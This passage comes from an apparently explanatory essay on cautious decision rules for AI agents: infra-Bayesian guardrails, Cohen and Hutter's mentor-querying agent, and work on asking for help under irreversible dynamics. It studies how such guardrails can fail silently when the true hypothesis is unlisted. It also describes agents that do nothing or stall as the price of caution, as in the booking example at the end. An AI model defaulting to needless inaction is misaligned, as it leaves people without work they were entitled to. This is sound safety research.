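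Levi's full procedure would probably have done better. If the agent admits both the safe and the risky world, both arms are E-admissible, because the better arm is best in the safe world and the worse arm is best in the risky one. The security rule then picks the worse arm, which carries no risk of a 1,000 loss. In safe worlds, however, the procedure would have had the same losses as the infra-Bayesian agent.

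### What the designer has to guess, and what caution costs

Gärdenfors and Sahlin let the decision maker set ρ0 according to how much epistemic risk she will accept. In the AI designs, a designer chooses β, α or *r* in advance, and other people bear the consequences. Hill's approach would require the cut-off to vary with the stakes, but none of these three does. In the proofs, how strict the cut-off must be depends on the true hypothesis's starting probability, which a designer can't look up without knowing which hypothesis is true. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the starting probability of the demonstrator's real policy, but says that the designer will have to estimate that probability.

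These designs rank the whole list of hypotheses again at every step, so an agent that drops the true hypothesis can readmit it later. But one irreversible action in the meantime may cause a disaster, which is why the theorems cover every step at once.

A hypothesis that was never listed cannot gain probability later. If the true hypothesis is missing and the data are independent, the probabilities settle on the listed theories that come closest to predicting the observations. A deadly action may be safe according to all of these theories, and the guardrail gives no warning when this happens. Cohen and Hutter address this by listing every world-model that a computer could simulate, but nobody can run the resulting agent. Infra-Bayesianism requires only that the truth fit one of the partial descriptions, but its guarantee also fails if none of them fits.

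The drawback of caution is that agents sometimes do nothing or have to ask for help. In the gambling experiment, the episode ended whenever the guardrail rejected all ten arms. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier finding that extreme pessimism without a cut-off did more harm than good. Their own agent asks its mentor less and less often, but they give no rate for the decline. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for an agent that can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are permanent.

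These designs assume that the mentor answers in time and knows better than the agent. If nobody answers, the agent has to do nothing, which the designs tend to treat as safe. Waiting isn't safe for Miss Julie's agent at two in the morning, because somebody else may book the last seat in the meantime.
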